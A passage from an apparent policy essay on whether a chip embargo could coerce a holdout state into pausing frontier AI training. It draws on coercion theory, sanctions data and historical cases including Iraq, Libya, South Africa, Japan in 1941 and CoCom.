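A target may also doubt whether relief, once granted, will last. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, put this doubt at the centre of their theory. They argue that a rational target considers both how likely the coercer is to carry out its threat and how likely it is to refrain from further demands if the target complies. Greater power makes the threat more believable, because a strong state expects to win a fight. For the same reason, it makes restraint less believable, because a strong state can profitably threaten again. Cebul and colleagues therefore conclude that we can't determine from theory alone whether more power helps or harms coercion.

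Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, offers a related explanation for why strong coercers fail. A state that gives in loses what it concedes and may also gain a reputation for giving in, so it may resist a demand it would otherwise accept. Sechser's main example is Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted a naval base, islands and a new border to protect Leningrad from German attack. Finland refused, fought for more than three months and ended up ceding more than he had first demanded. A coercer can in principle make up for the target's loss of reputation with a side payment or a smaller demand, but Sechser argues that powerful coercers tend to underestimate this loss and so offer too little.

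We can use the formula to estimate the side payment needed. When the holdout saw a 70% chance of punishment after complying, the gap was worth 20 and pausing meant losing 30, so the coalition would need to offer a payment worth more than 10. If the holdout saw only a 30% chance of receiving it, the coalition would have to promise more than 33. Paying in advance would remove that doubt, but the holdout could then take the money and keep training.

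Cebul and colleagues instead think the target resists because it expects further demands whatever it does, so it sees no point in giving up today what it can keep a little longer. On Sechser's account, a coalition could win over a holdout with compensation and modest demands. But compensation would do little to remove the fear that Cebul and colleagues describe, so the coalition would have to convince the holdout that it would stop at its first demand. Pauly makes a similar point when he objects that bribes don't address the sources of suspicion. A holdout could well have both worries.

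The difficulty can arise even if nobody is being deceptive. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) describes commitment problems, in which states reject a deal they would both prefer to fighting. They reject it because one of them will later have an incentive to break it and nobody can enforce it. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone.

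One of Fearon's versions concerns states whose relative power is changing. Suppose two states dispute a territory and each has an even chance of winning a war over it. Next year one of them will have an 80% chance, and could then demand roughly four-fifths of the territory, plus a little more because its rival wants to avoid the damage of a war. Nothing will hold it to a promise made today to accept half. The weakening state may therefore prefer to fight now, even if it understands the other's motives perfectly.

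A pause could change relative power in the same way. A holdout that stopped for two years might see its research teams disperse and its chips age. If coalition members kept their own laboratories in better condition, or cheated, they would face a weaker opponent after the pause than before it. They could then ask it to close its chip factories or open its military computing centres to inspection. Even if they had no such plan when they made their first demand, the holdout would have to allow for it. Cebul and colleagues regard such shifts as an especially stark case of a more general problem, which is that a coercer that is already far stronger can return with new demands even if the first concession hardly changes the balance.

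Cebul and colleagues argue that a reputation for restraint, unlike greater power, strengthens a coercer's promise without weakening its threat. A coercer earns this reputation by keeping its bargains and making no further demands of states that comply. A target can infer something about the coercer's aims from this record. The coercer also has a reason to protect its reputation, because exploiting one target makes the next harder to persuade. Cebul and colleagues cite Bismarck, who took no Austrian territory after defeating Austria and later tied Germany into treaties to calm its neighbours. They tested the idea in a survey experiment about an imaginary crisis with China.

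Reputations fade over time, and some belong to a leader rather than a country. A new chip coalition would have no record of its own, so holdouts would probably judge it by its leading members. A government with a poor record could not repair it in time to help with the first embargo.

### Would the coalition want to stop anyway?

A sceptic could reply that the target needs no promise, because punishment also hurts the punisher. Once a state has what it wanted, it has no reason to continue an embargo or a war. The target knows this and can expect the harm to end, so *r* in the formula would be close to zero from the start. Pauly finds this assumption in the bargaining model of war, which scholars then extended to coercion in general.

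A chip embargo deprives Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and the memory makers of customers, and they would press their governments to reopen the market. This pressure lends some credibility to the assurance that the embargo will end if the target complies. But the assurance is less automatic than in a bombing campaign, because a government must keep ordering air strikes for them to continue, whereas export controls usually stay in force until somebody changes them. Officials who lift the controls also take a political risk that those who leave them alone avoid.

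Some members of a chip coalition might profit from continuing to deny China chips. Washington would still want to stay ahead if China paused. If American companies had also paused, a lead in training would be less useful to Washington, but chips also run finished models and military systems. The sceptic's argument works best when the coercer is a single actor, wants one thing and loses by punishing, and a chip coalition might meet none of those conditions.

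### How much assurance is enough

Targets don't need a certain assurance to give in. No assurance is ever certain, because a president can't bind the next one and no state can guarantee that it will never punish another again. If targets needed certainty, coercion would always fail, but it sometimes succeeds.

Pauly accepts that every concession is a gamble. The target needs only to think that its chance of escaping harm is good enough to justify complying. The highest chance of punishment after compliance that it can tolerate is *t* − *C*/*P*, which in the first example is 0.9 − 30/100, or 60%. The holdout could therefore believe that the embargo would probably continue after it paused and still find pausing slightly better than defiance. This means even an imperfect promise can be useful, and Pauly notes that promises without binding commitments can still produce more cooperation than no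 promises.

This weakens the second premise of the case against unassured chip denial. Coercion can work without a firm belief in relief, as long as the target thinks complying will reduce its chance of harm by enough to outweigh what it gives up by complying. The more severe the threat, the smaller that reduction needs to be. At a harm of 140, the holdout in the example could tolerate a 68% chance of punishment after complying, and at 300 it could tolerate nearly 80%. Increasing the harm would never persuade it only if it thought punishment was equally likely whether or not it complied.

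Pauly also distinguishes a coercer that never lifts its sanctions from one that lifts them and reimposes them years later. The first worries targets more, because they would get nothing for their concession. A holdout that kept its chips in storage and its engineers employed could restart if sanctions returned, so it might accept relief that could end with the next American election, though it would still have lost time.

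Enough harm might make up for a weak promise of sanctions relief, but the harm chip denial can do quickly is limited. Even a complete embargo would remove only about a third of China's computing power immediately. To do much more harm quickly, the coalition would have to add financial sanctions, trade bans or threats of force. Each would give China more to lose, but might also continue after China complied.

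## What experiments, datasets and past cases show about assurances

The argument's second premise is that coercion succeeds only if the target believes it can escape the harm by complying. By the formula, this should be true of a government that weighs its options carefully. Real governments may be too proud, frightened or distracted to reason this way, so the premise also needs to be tested in experiments with people and against historical cases.

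### A survey experiment on a threat from China

Cebul and colleagues ran their experiment online in March 2018, with a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Each respondent played an adviser to the US president in an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demands that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu. It threatens to harass American patrols to push them out of nearby waters if Washington refuses. China's president adds that he looks forward to peaceful relations once the dispute is over.

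The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the area, and whether China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam to divide the Paracel Islands or had since pressed Vietnam to renegotiate it. Respondents chose one of four answers to China's demand, from accepting it to rejecting it even if more than 100 Americans died. They then rated how likely China was to challenge American forces if Washington refused, and how likely it was to do so even if Washington gave in. The first rating measures belief in the threat, and the second, reverse-scored, measures belief in the assurance.

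The table gives the average effect of each fact, in points on the survey's scales, from the regressions in Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro's (2021) *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances, Supplemental Appendix (Online)*.

| Change in the story | Belief in the threat (5-point scale) | Belief in the assurance (5-point scale) | Willingness to resist (4-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China kept its deal with Vietnam instead of reopening it | No detectable change | +0.34 | −0.29 |
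| China had military superiority instead of the United States | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |

A good record made China's promise more believable without weakening its threat, and it made respondents about 13% less willing to resist. The effect was modest, as China's record accounted for less than 2% of the variation in willingness to resist.

As the assurance dilemma predicts, Chinese superiority made the threat more believable and the promise less so, but on balance respondents became more willing to give in. Cebul and colleagues point out that the median respondent thought China only as likely as not to carry out its threat, so extra power could still make the threat much more believable. If everyone already believes a coercer's threats, more power might add little to them and still make its promises less believable.

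The experiment is less conclusive about why a good record helped. The researchers could randomise China's record but not what respondents believed about its promises. Their analysis suggests that a good record helped partly by making respondents believe the assurance, provided that no unmeasured factor influenced both that belief and the willingness to resist. Respondents also said what Washington should do before they were asked about China's likely behaviour, so some may have adjusted their beliefs to justify the advice they had already given.

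The wording may also have exaggerated the effect. In the version where China reopened the deal, respondents read that Vietnam doubted China would ever be satisfied with a compromise, which comes close to telling them what to conclude. The survey also compared a good record with a bad one, so it doesn't show how people would respond to a coercer with no record, such as a new chip coalition.

A survey of the public also can't show how much a leader would care. Respondents risked nothing, whereas a leader who gives in may lose office and a leader who resists may start a war. The islands in the scenario were also Japan's, so the United States would have lost less by giving in than a holdout would lose by pausing. Cebul and colleagues argue that ordinary citizens are a harder test of their theory, since experienced decision-makers think further ahead and should worry more about later demands.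 To check this, they looked separately at the 296 respondents over 40 with a college degree. In this group, China's record affected willingness to resist about 50% more, but these respondents are still a poor proxy for a leader such as Xi Jinping.

### How often coercion succeeds

Pauly begins his book with four estimates of how often coercion works. Three concern American threats:

- 18%, from Barry Blechman and Stephen Kaplan's 1978 study of how the United States used its armed forces for political ends
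- 29%, from the 1994 edition of *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, in which George and Simons found two successes in seven detailed cases
- 31%, from a 2003 review by the political scientist Robert Art

The fourth, 36%, comes from Sechser's 2011 dataset of military threats by states around the world. It covers attempts to compel by the stronger side, as measured by military spending.

These numbers depend heavily on what each scholar counts as success. Art's estimate comes from a book he edited with Patrick Cronin, which Cebul and colleagues summarise as finding no complete success among 15 prominent cases and more failures than qualified successes.

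The best-known count of economic sanctions has the same problem. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, scored each episode on how far the target did what the sanctioning state wanted and how much the sanctions contributed. The 2007 edition judged 34% of 204 episodes at least partly successful. Pape had already challenged an earlier edition, which counted 40 successes in 115 cases, in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997). He accepted only five of the 40, which cut the success rate from 35% to about 4%. He attributed 18 of the others to the use of force, found no evidence that the target had conceded in eight, ruled that six were not economic sanctions, and considered three impossible to determine.

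Pape may have been too strict, since governments often combine sanctions with force and both can contribute. But his standard is more relevant to a coalition that hopes a chip embargo will work without military threats.

Pauly's own count of attempts to stop nuclear weapons programmes gives a much higher success rate. Of 21 attempts that used threats of sanctions or force, he counts 15 as successes, or 71%. But he counts any concession as a success, even a temporary one, such as closing a facility or cancelling a purchase. He includes South Africa's retreat from a nuclear test in 1977, although it went on to build six bombs. He also includes its disarmament after 1989, which he attributes mainly to domestic politics. Treating those two as failures would lower the rate to 62%.

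Sanctions can also end without succeeding. *The Termination of International Sanctions* (Attia, Grauvogel and von Soest, 2020) separates cases in which the target complied from those in which the sanctioning state gave up. Fiona McGillivray and Allan Stam found in 2004 that a change of leader in a non-democratic state strongly affected how long sanctions lasted, but a change of leader in a democracy did not. A target of American sanctions therefore can't count on the next election to bring relief.

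None of these rates show whether missing assurances caused the failures. Coercion can also fail because the threat is weak or the demand requires a large concession, and a dataset of demands and outcomes can't show whether a target resisted for those reasons or because it feared punishment after complying.

A later study by Sechser, as described by Cebul and colleagues, found that targets were more likely to resist coercers that were nearby, had been aggressive towards them before, or could project military power. All three make further demands more likely, so the pattern is consistent with targets fearing that the coercer would break its promises. But Sechser acknowledges that the data don't record what the targets feared.

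### Threats that never had to be carried out

Success rates also miss states that gave in before anyone punished them. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller found that from the late 1970s, the expectation of sanctions deterred many governments that depended on the United States from seeking nuclear weapons. Those that went ahead could mostly manage without American trade and aid. Sanctions therefore looked ineffective because Washington imposed them on the states least likely to yield.

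Suppose 50 governments are tempted to start a nuclear programme and 40 of them depend on American trade. The threat of sanctions stops 36 of those 40. The other four start programmes, as do the ten that don't depend on American trade. Washington sanctions all 14, and three give in. A dataset of imposed sanctions would record three successes in 14 attempts, or 21%. Yet the policy would have stopped 39 of the 50 governments, or 78%.

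Miller's finding suggests that a coalition could deter states from starting frontier AI programmes, especially states that import all their chips, but that embargoes already in force are less likely to work. By the time the coalition cut off a holdout, that government would have heard the threat and decided it could live with the consequences.

Selection also keeps broken promises out of the record. Pauly argues that coercers who can't make believable promises rarely win concessions, so they get few chances to break their promises. We would therefore see few betrayals even if most coercers were untrustworthy. To find out whether fear of betrayal stopped a government from complying, we need to know what its leaders said to each other at the time.

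### Iraq: a written promise that one government could block

Iraq provides unusually good evidence of this kind, because Saddam Hussein recorded meetings with his advisers and American forces captured the tapes in 2003.

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687 on April 3, 1991, requiring Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to let inspectors confirm that it had. In return, the Council promised that the ban on Iraqi exports, chiefly oil, would lapse once the Council agreed that Iraq had met these demands. The sanctions did severe harm because Iraq had imported 70% of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals before the war.

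However, the United States could veto that agreement, and in May 1991 Robert Gates, the deputy national security adviser, said that all possible sanctions would stay until Saddam was gone. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, rejected the idea that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. In October 1998 Congress made support for removing Saddam's government official policy.

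In Pauly's account, Saddam first wanted to resume enriching uranium after the war, but the danger of renewed attack changed his mind. He had his chemical and biological weapons destroyed and admitted the inspectors. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who ran the weapons programmes, advised him to declare only what the inspectors already knew, and he did. Iraq expected a short inspection and quick sanctions relief. By August 1991 Saddam was telling advisers that changing your behaviour doesn't help when an enemy has decided to hurt you, because "the harm won't be less."

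Even so, Iraq kept making concessions for some time. When they brought no relief, Saddam provoked a crisis on the Kuwaiti border in 1994 to try to split the countries supporting sanctions. After Kamil defected in August 1995, Iraq disclosed far more about its past programmes because it assumed he would reveal them anyway, but this brought no relief either. Saddam came to see his choice as "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". According to a passage that Cebul and colleagues quote, his foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained to the inspectors that Iraq could go from 20% compliance to 70% and be treated as if it had done nothing. Iraq stopped cooperating in 1998, and the inspectors left that December, just before American and British air strikes.

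The recordings show Saddam and his circle trying to get the sanctions removed and failing to see how. Pauly therefore disagrees with some scholars who blame Saddam's defiance on weak sanctions, though he accepts their point that the leaders passed the hardship on to ordinary Iraqis. The timing also supports Pauly, since Iraq conceded most while its leaders hoped for relief and stopped after they lost that hope.

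But two things complicate the case. Iraq had repeatedly lied to the inspectors, so Washington had grounds for doubting that it had disarmed. And once American policy openly required Saddam's removal, he could not accept the demand, which Pauly concedes helps to explain the failure after 1998. Even a fully believable promise to lift sanctions would not have persuaded Saddam to accept his own overthrow.

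A chip coalition would repeat the American mistake if its treaty promised China relief in return for a verified pause, but a member that could block relief then announced that the embargo would last until China changed its policy on Taiwan.

### Libya: a promise kept for eight years

Libya approached Britain in March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, and offered to discuss its weapons programmes. After nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, it announced on December 19 that it would give up the programmes. The United States lifted most of its economic sanctions the following year and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

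Pauly accepts that the invasion of Iraq made Muammar Qaddafi more willing to consider a deal. American troops had captured Saddam only six days before the announcement, and Qaddafi may have feared he would be next. But Pauly finds that each increase in the threat also led Qaddafi to ask for more assurance, because he suspected that the two governments meant to disarm him and then attack anyway. The two governments excluded officials who might have wrecked the talks. They also showed the Libyans intelligence from inside the black-market network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who had supplied Libya's nuclear equipment, so Qaddafi could see that a confession would reveal little they didn't already know.

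The evidence on Libya is thinner than on Iraq. Nobody knows what happened to the Libyan government's archives after the 2011 civil war, so Pauly relies more on the recollections of American and British participants, who have an interest in crediting their own diplomacy. The case is at least as consistent with the simpler view that Qaddafi needed both a frightening threat and a tolerable way out. Libya also gave up relatively little, since its nuclear programme had struggled to make technical progress, whereas a state with working frontier laboratories would be giving up much more.

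In 2011 Libyans rose against Qaddafi, and the rebels overthrew him with the help of American, British and other NATO aircraft and killed him that October. The Western governments were responding to a new crisis, in which he was threatening his own population, and they might have intervened even if he had never agreed to disarm. But a leader considering disarmament will notice that Qaddafi had given up a weapons programme that might have protected him.

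Qaddafi's fall has not made such bargains impossible, since Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme four years later. Western governments kept their promise to lift sanctions on Libya, but a military intervention later brought Qaddafi down, and no schedule for sanctions relief could have prevented that. A holdout worried about air strikes on its data centres would therefore need a promise about force as well as one about sanctions.

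### South Africa: two demands and one set of sanctions

From 1975 the United States pressed South Africa's white-minority government to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and open all its nuclear facilities to inspection. Foreign governments were also punishing it for apartheid, its system of racial segregation. Pauly argues that South African leaders came to see both kinds of pressure as one campaign that would continue even if they signed the treaty.

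The first confrontation came in August 1977, after Soviet satellites spotted a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. The Americans threatened serious consequences and offered to show the South Africans photographs of the site. President Carter wrote on a memo that all he wanted was "no test" and that the South Africans could save face by lying about their plans. Within days South Africa promised not to test a bomb.

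The promise did not end the weapons programme. South Africa's embassy in Washington reported that American pressure would be difficult to slow, whatever Pretoria did. Andre Buys, who later led a working group on nuclear strategy, recalled the reasoning years later: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty." By the end of 1979, South Africa had completed its first nuclear device.

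On September 3, 1985, with creditors calling in loans, South African ministers and officials met to review the country's nuclear weapons programme. They scrapped plans to produce plutonium but kept the goal of seven weapons, and never considered joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The following year the US Congress overrode President Reagan's veto of a sanctions law aimed mainly at apartheid. The law also banned nuclear cooperation until South Africa signed the treaty. When the foreign minister, Pik Botha, showed some interest in signing, an American envoy told him that relief from the broader sanctions would depend on political reform.

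F. W. de Klerk became president of South Africa in September 1989 and decided to give way on both apartheid and nuclear weapons. The American sanctions law listed five conditions for relief, including the release of political prisoners and the start of negotiations on democracy. De Klerk had met them by June 1991. On July 10, 1991, South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and President George H. W. Bush lifted the sanctions the same day.

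The South African case is poor evidence that assurance produced disarmament, although it looks like a model of relief delivered on schedule. Pauly himself thinks the decisive motive was racist, because white leaders did not want a Black-majority government to inherit the bombs. South Africa had also become safer as Soviet power declined and after a December 1988 agreement for Cuban troops to leave Angola.

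The case is better evidence about South Africa's earlier defiance. The embassy reports date from 1977, so they can't be excuses invented later. But South Africa also wanted the bomb because it felt surrounded by enemies, and American pressure over the treaty was inconsistent. When Reagan met Botha in 1981, he did not insist that South Africa sign, and he seemed impressed by Botha's argument that uncertainty about the bomb was a useful deterrent. It's hard to know whether a clear offer of relief would have been enough.

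To reward South Africa for signing the treaty, Washington would also have had to ease some of the pressure against apartheid. Many members of Congress cared more about apartheid than about the treaty, and they had good reason to refuse.

### Is assurance necessary, or does it merely help?

Pauly divides the Iraqi and South African cases into 12 periods and rates how credible the target found the threats and the promises in each. He rates the threats as highly credible in all 12, so their credibility can't explain why the target yielded in some periods and not in others. The credibility of the promises matches the outcomes much more closely. The target made at least a partial concession in all five periods where he rates it medium or high, but conceded in only one of the seven where he rates it low.

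The pattern is striking, but it comes from only two countries, and Pauly knew how each period ended when he rated it. He attributes one of the five concessions, South Africa's disarmament, to other causes. Causation may also run the other way, since leaders who have already decided to comply have a motive to persuade themselves that they will be rewarded.

Pauly says his theory would lose support if targets gave in after seeing credible threats alone. The single concession made under low trust seems to be an example. In late 2002, with the United States preparing to invade, Saddam readmitted the inspectors although he had little faith in American promises. Pauly replies that Iraq no longer had a weapons programme to concede. But Washington was demanding inspections, and Saddam allowed them. If we excuse every such concession, it is hard to see what could refute the theory.

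The formula explains this better, because the threatened harm was enormous and Saddam gave up fairly little by readmitting the inspectors. He may also have hoped that readmitting them would persuade other governments to oppose the war.

The cases therefore fit the weaker version of the premise, that a target needs some chance of escaping sanctions but need not firmly believe relief will come. That minimum is almost a logical requirement. Further assurance seems to help, but the cases can't show how much a coalition would have to provide. Pausing frontier AI would probably be a far greater sacrifice for China than readmitting inspectors was for Iraq, so a coalition should not expect to get a pause in return for as little.

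Stronger evidence against the premise would be a government that gave up something valuable even though its own records show it expected the punishment to continue. Iraq's destruction of its weapons in 1991 comes closest, given what Saddam told his advisers that August. But a 2004 CIA assessment concluded that Iraqi leaders were at first optimistic that inspections and sanctions would end quickly.

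## When a denied state escalates instead of bargaining

Iraq could do little in the 1990s about sanctions that seemed to have no end. A stronger state could seize what the coalition withholds, attack the governments responsible, or hurry to finish the forbidden project before its supplies run out.

### Why acting early can look least bad

In the formula so far, the target can either comply or defy the coercer and endure whatever follows. Suppose it can also escalate, with an expected loss of *E*. It will escalate if *E* is lower than both *t* × *P*, the loss from holding out, and *C* + *r* × *P*, the loss from complying.

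In the earlier example, an embargo did 100 units of harm and pausing did 30. The holdout saw a 90% chance of an embargo if it defied the coalition and a 70% chance even if it complied, so it expected 90 units of harm from defying and 100 from complying. If it expects 85 from escalating, escalation is its least bad choice, even though the expected loss is still heavy.

Timing matters because an embargo weakens its target. Suppose escalating next year would mean a loss of 120 for the holdout, because it would have fewer working chips and the coalition would be better prepared. By then the holdout would rather endure the embargo, so if it is going to escalate, it has to do so now. Fearon's weakening state likewise fights today because it expects a worse bargain tomorrow.

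A harsher embargo increases the danger of escalation. If the harm rises from 100 to 140, the denied state would lose 126 by holding out and 128 by complying. It would still lose 85 by escalating, assuming that escalation would free it from the embargo, so escalation's advantage over the next-best choice grows from 5 units to 41.

Believable exit terms have the opposite effect. With the harm back at 100, the holdout would pause if it put the chance of continued punishment below 55%, because its expected loss from complying would then be less than 85. But exit terms don't help if the demand is too great. If pausing itself meant a loss of 90, the holdout would escalate even if it trusted the coalition completely.

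A holdout can escalate without going to war. Its easiest way to act early might be to put all its chips into one enormous training run before they wear out. The embargo would then have hastened the kind of training run the coalition wanted to prevent.

### Provocation is a different problem

A state may also escalate because the pressure itself makes it angry or afraid of looking weak. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, call this provocation, and argue that coercion makes backing down more damaging by putting a country's honour and reputation at stake. In the formula, provocation increases *C*.

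They tested the idea in February 2016 on 1,761 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, after registering their analysis in advance. Everyone read about a tense dispute with China over American military operations in the East China Sea. A control group read nothing more. Each of the other four groups read about one recent incident:

- **Attack:** China shot down an American plane, killing the pilot.
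- **Collision:** A Chinese plane made several dangerously close passes and hit an American plane, killing its pilot.
- **Near miss:** The Chinese plane made the same passes but did not hit the American plane.
- **Accident:** An American pilot died when his plane crashed in a storm.

The attack raised the share of respondents willing to use force from 40% to 64%. The share who would accept at least a low risk of war rose from 42% to 58%, and the share who would accept some military deaths rose from 27% to 38%.

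These respondents judged China's intentions to be more aggressive than the control group did, but the collision and the near miss help to rule this out as the full explanation. Only chance separated the two events, and respondents drew similar conclusions about China from both, yet support for force was 58% after the collision and 46% after the near miss. The collision also increased willingness to bear economic costs, but its effects on tolerance for deaths and war risk were too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. The storm had no detectable effect on any measure, so losing a pilot does not harden people's resolve unless an opponent is involved.

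The experiment shows that provocation exists, but gives little indication of how strongly an embargo would provoke. Dafoe and colleagues think deaths are especially provocative, and a chip ban causes none. They also surveyed the public rather than leaders. Public anger may still constrain leaders, including in China. Dafoe, Liu and colleagues argue from Chinese evidence in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (2022) that leaders who invoke foreign provocations face more disapproval if they then fail to act tough. But Chinese leaders may also have ways to calm the public. Quek and Johnston examined several, such as citing the harm conflict would do to the country's development, in a 2015 survey experiment in China.

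Exit terms address a target's fear of what will happen after it complies. They don't make complying less humiliating, and could make it more so if the coalition published them as a list of concessions. Dafoe and colleagues note that governments often make coercive demands in private first and seldom state them explicitly in public. A coalition could do the same, but the target might then worry that coalition members would deny a promise made in private.

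### The oil embargo on Japan

Japan in 1941 is the hard case for the view that denying a vital input is a safe alternative to force. According to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record 2009), a study for the US Army War College, Japan imported 90% of its oil, and 75–80% of those imports came from the United States. The only other convenient source was the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. Talks with the Dutch about extra supplies had failed, according to an account on Utrecht University's website.

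Japan had been fighting to conquer China since 1937, and Washington had responded by gradually restricting exports, from aviation fuel to scrap iron and copper. In July 1941 Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, within reach of the East Indies and British Malaya. On July 26 President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States, so Japan needed official permission to spend its dollars there.

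Roosevelt apparently did not mean to stop all oil sales. He described the freeze as a "noose around Japan's neck" that he could jerk now and then, and had predicted that a complete cutoff would drive Japan to attack the East Indies. But officials at the State and Treasury departments, led by Dean Acheson, favoured harsher measures and refused every Japanese application. When Roosevelt discovered this some weeks later, he let the embargo stand. Record considers his reasons unclear, though Roosevelt may have feared that a reversal would look like a retreat. Lehmann (2009) argues instead that the embargo was deliberate, the product of a policy dating from soon after the First World War.

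Japan's fuel reserves would last 18–24 months at normal consumption, and less in a major campaign. On September 6 the head of Japan's planning board warned that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict limits on civilian use. A week later the war minister was telling students to save fuel, according to documents held by JACAR, a Japanese historical archive.

The military balance was also worsening for Japan. Record reports that Japan's naval tonnage was 70% of America's in late 1941, and that Japanese planners correctly expected it to fall to 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. They doubted they could win a long war but thought their chances would never be better. In November 1941 the prime minister, Hideki Tojo, said he feared Japan would become a "third-class nation" within two or three years if it waited.

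### Did Japan see an acceptable exit?

Washington offered to restore trade if Japan left China and Indochina and abandoned its alliance with Germany and Italy. Japanese leaders objected to giving up what they had conquered, and they doubted that the demands would stop there. A paper prepared for the September 6 conference predicted that the United States was "sure to demand more and more concessions on our part." Japanese leaders feared that withdrawing from China would mean withdrawing from Manchuria too, which Japan had seized in 1931 and Washington had never recognised as a separate state.

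In November the two governments came closer to a smaller bargain. On November 20 Japan offered to move its troops out of southern Indochina and proposed that neither country advance by force elsewhere in South-East Asia or the South Pacific, according to ibiblio's *Draft Proposal Handed by the Japanese Ambassador* (1941). In return it wanted trade restored, a supply of oil and an end to American interference in its war with China.

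American officials drafted a reply proposing a *modus vivendi*, a temporary arrangement. Japan would leave southern Indochina and reduce its total forces in Indochina to their July 26 level, as Australia's minister in Washington reported in *Mr R.G. Casey, Minister to the United States, to Mr John Curtin*. The United States would resume monthly sales of fuel for civilian use. The text published by the U.S. State Department limited the arrangement to three months unless both sides renewed it, and attached an outline of a wider settlement marked "tentative and without commitment".

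Secretary of State Cordell Hull never presented the temporary arrangement. China objected strongly, and Hull felt Britain had given him too little support. On November 26 he handed Japan only a version of the wider outline, now known as the Hull note, which called for withdrawal from China and Indochina.

The Japan Times' *Countdown to catastrophe* (2002) explains that it is still disputed whether the Hull note was an ultimatum. It was not one by George's definition, because it set no deadline. Hull also opened it by claiming some progress in the talks, according to the text reproduced by the USC US-China Institute. Japan had set its own deadline on November 1, when its leaders decided to go to war in early December unless diplomacy succeeded by the end of November. The first ships of the Pearl Harbor force began leaving their base on November 10. The note therefore did not start the attack,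 though a better offer could have stopped it.

Some historians put much of the blame on the American terms. Bruce Russett, whom Record quotes, thinks Japan would not have attacked without the embargo. John Toland argues that Washington could have kept Japan out of South-East Asia and loosened Japanese ties with Germany, but "insisted on the liberation of China", a goal it had never intended to fight for. In *American reaction*, Akira Iriye suggests that Roosevelt might have considered resuming oil sales if Japan left South-East Asia and promised not to attack the British and Dutch empires.

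Other evidence suggests that no bargain was available. Ian Kershaw contends that no faction of Japan's elite could give up the goals of victory in China and domination of the Far East. On July 2, before the embargo, Japan's leaders approved the move into southern Indochina and accepted that it might mean war with Britain and the United States. By mid-November, Tojo's cabinet would not consider any terms less favourable than its "absolutely final proposal", according to ibiblio's *Appendix D. Review of the diplomatic conversations*.

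Record thinks Japan's ambitions made war probable by the end of 1941, but also that Washington might have avoided it by accepting part of Japan's empire. He believes Washington was never prepared to make any concessions, even in a temporary arrangement. U.S. officials did draft such an arrangement, but Hull's decision not to present it is consistent with Record's view.

Both camps could be right about different bargains. A promise to end the embargo, however believable, would probably not have persuaded Japan to leave China, because Japan would have had to give up too much. A smaller exchange of southern Indochina for oil was more plausible, since both sides had drafted a version of it, though they still disagreed widely about how much oil Japan would get and whether America would keep helping China. Three months of civilian fuel would not have solved Japan's long-term problem, but it might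 have delayed Tokyo's decision until after the German defeat outside Moscow that December, which could have made war look less attractive.

### Four decades of denial without a war

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) describe it in *Hard Then, Harder Now* as an informal arrangement whose members met in Paris to agree on lists of banned goods, including computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery. It lasted until 1994 without causing a war.

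CoCom would have failed the first test of coercion, because its members wanted to keep their military lead and asked for nothing in return for lifting its controls. They sometimes approved exceptions, including sales of computers, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 account by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. But Soviet leaders could not end the controls by complying, and they did not go to war over them, so the lack of a path to relief evidently does not lead to war on its own.

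The Soviet Union could wait out Western export controls. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* notes that trade between the blocs was limited from the start, partly because Stalin had not sought it. The Soviets had their own oil and usually found substitutes for Western goods inside the bloc, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2025). They also smuggled, spied and bought through third countries. In 1987 American analysts found that Soviet submarines had unusually quiet propellers, and investigators discovered that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets advanced milling machines in breach of export rules.

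The controls harmed the Soviet Union slowly, which was very different from watching the navy's fuel run out. Maurice Mountain, who had run the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy's inability to absorb and spread new technology probably mattered more.

An attack would also have been far more dangerous for Moscow than for Tokyo. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, and for most of the embargo each side could have devastated the other. In the formula, Moscow had little to lose by holding out and risked ruin if it escalated. A single case can't show which of these factors mattered more, because nuclear weapons might have prevented a war even if the embargo had been much harsher.

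### Which case a chip embargo resembles

The table compares both cases with an embargo that a coalition imposed on China to make it pause.

| Condition | Japan, 1941 | Soviet bloc, 1949–1994 | China under a chip embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the harm | Fuel for two years at most | Gradual lag in technology | Rented computing lost at once; owned chips last for years |
| Dependence on the coalition | Most of its oil | Low | High for the best chips and for memory |
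| Substitutes | East Indies oil, by conquest | Bloc production, smuggling, espionage | Domestic chips, smuggling, better algorithms |
| Nuclear deterrence | None | On both sides | On both sides |
| Demand | Leave China and Indochina | None | Stop frontier training |

On most of these conditions, China looks more like the Soviet Union. A chip can run for years, unlike the oil a navy burns, so an embargo would leave China with most of its present computing power. Lind and Mastanduno point out that China is also better than the Soviet Union was at using and improving on foreign technology. This makes denial less effective but also makes China less desperate.

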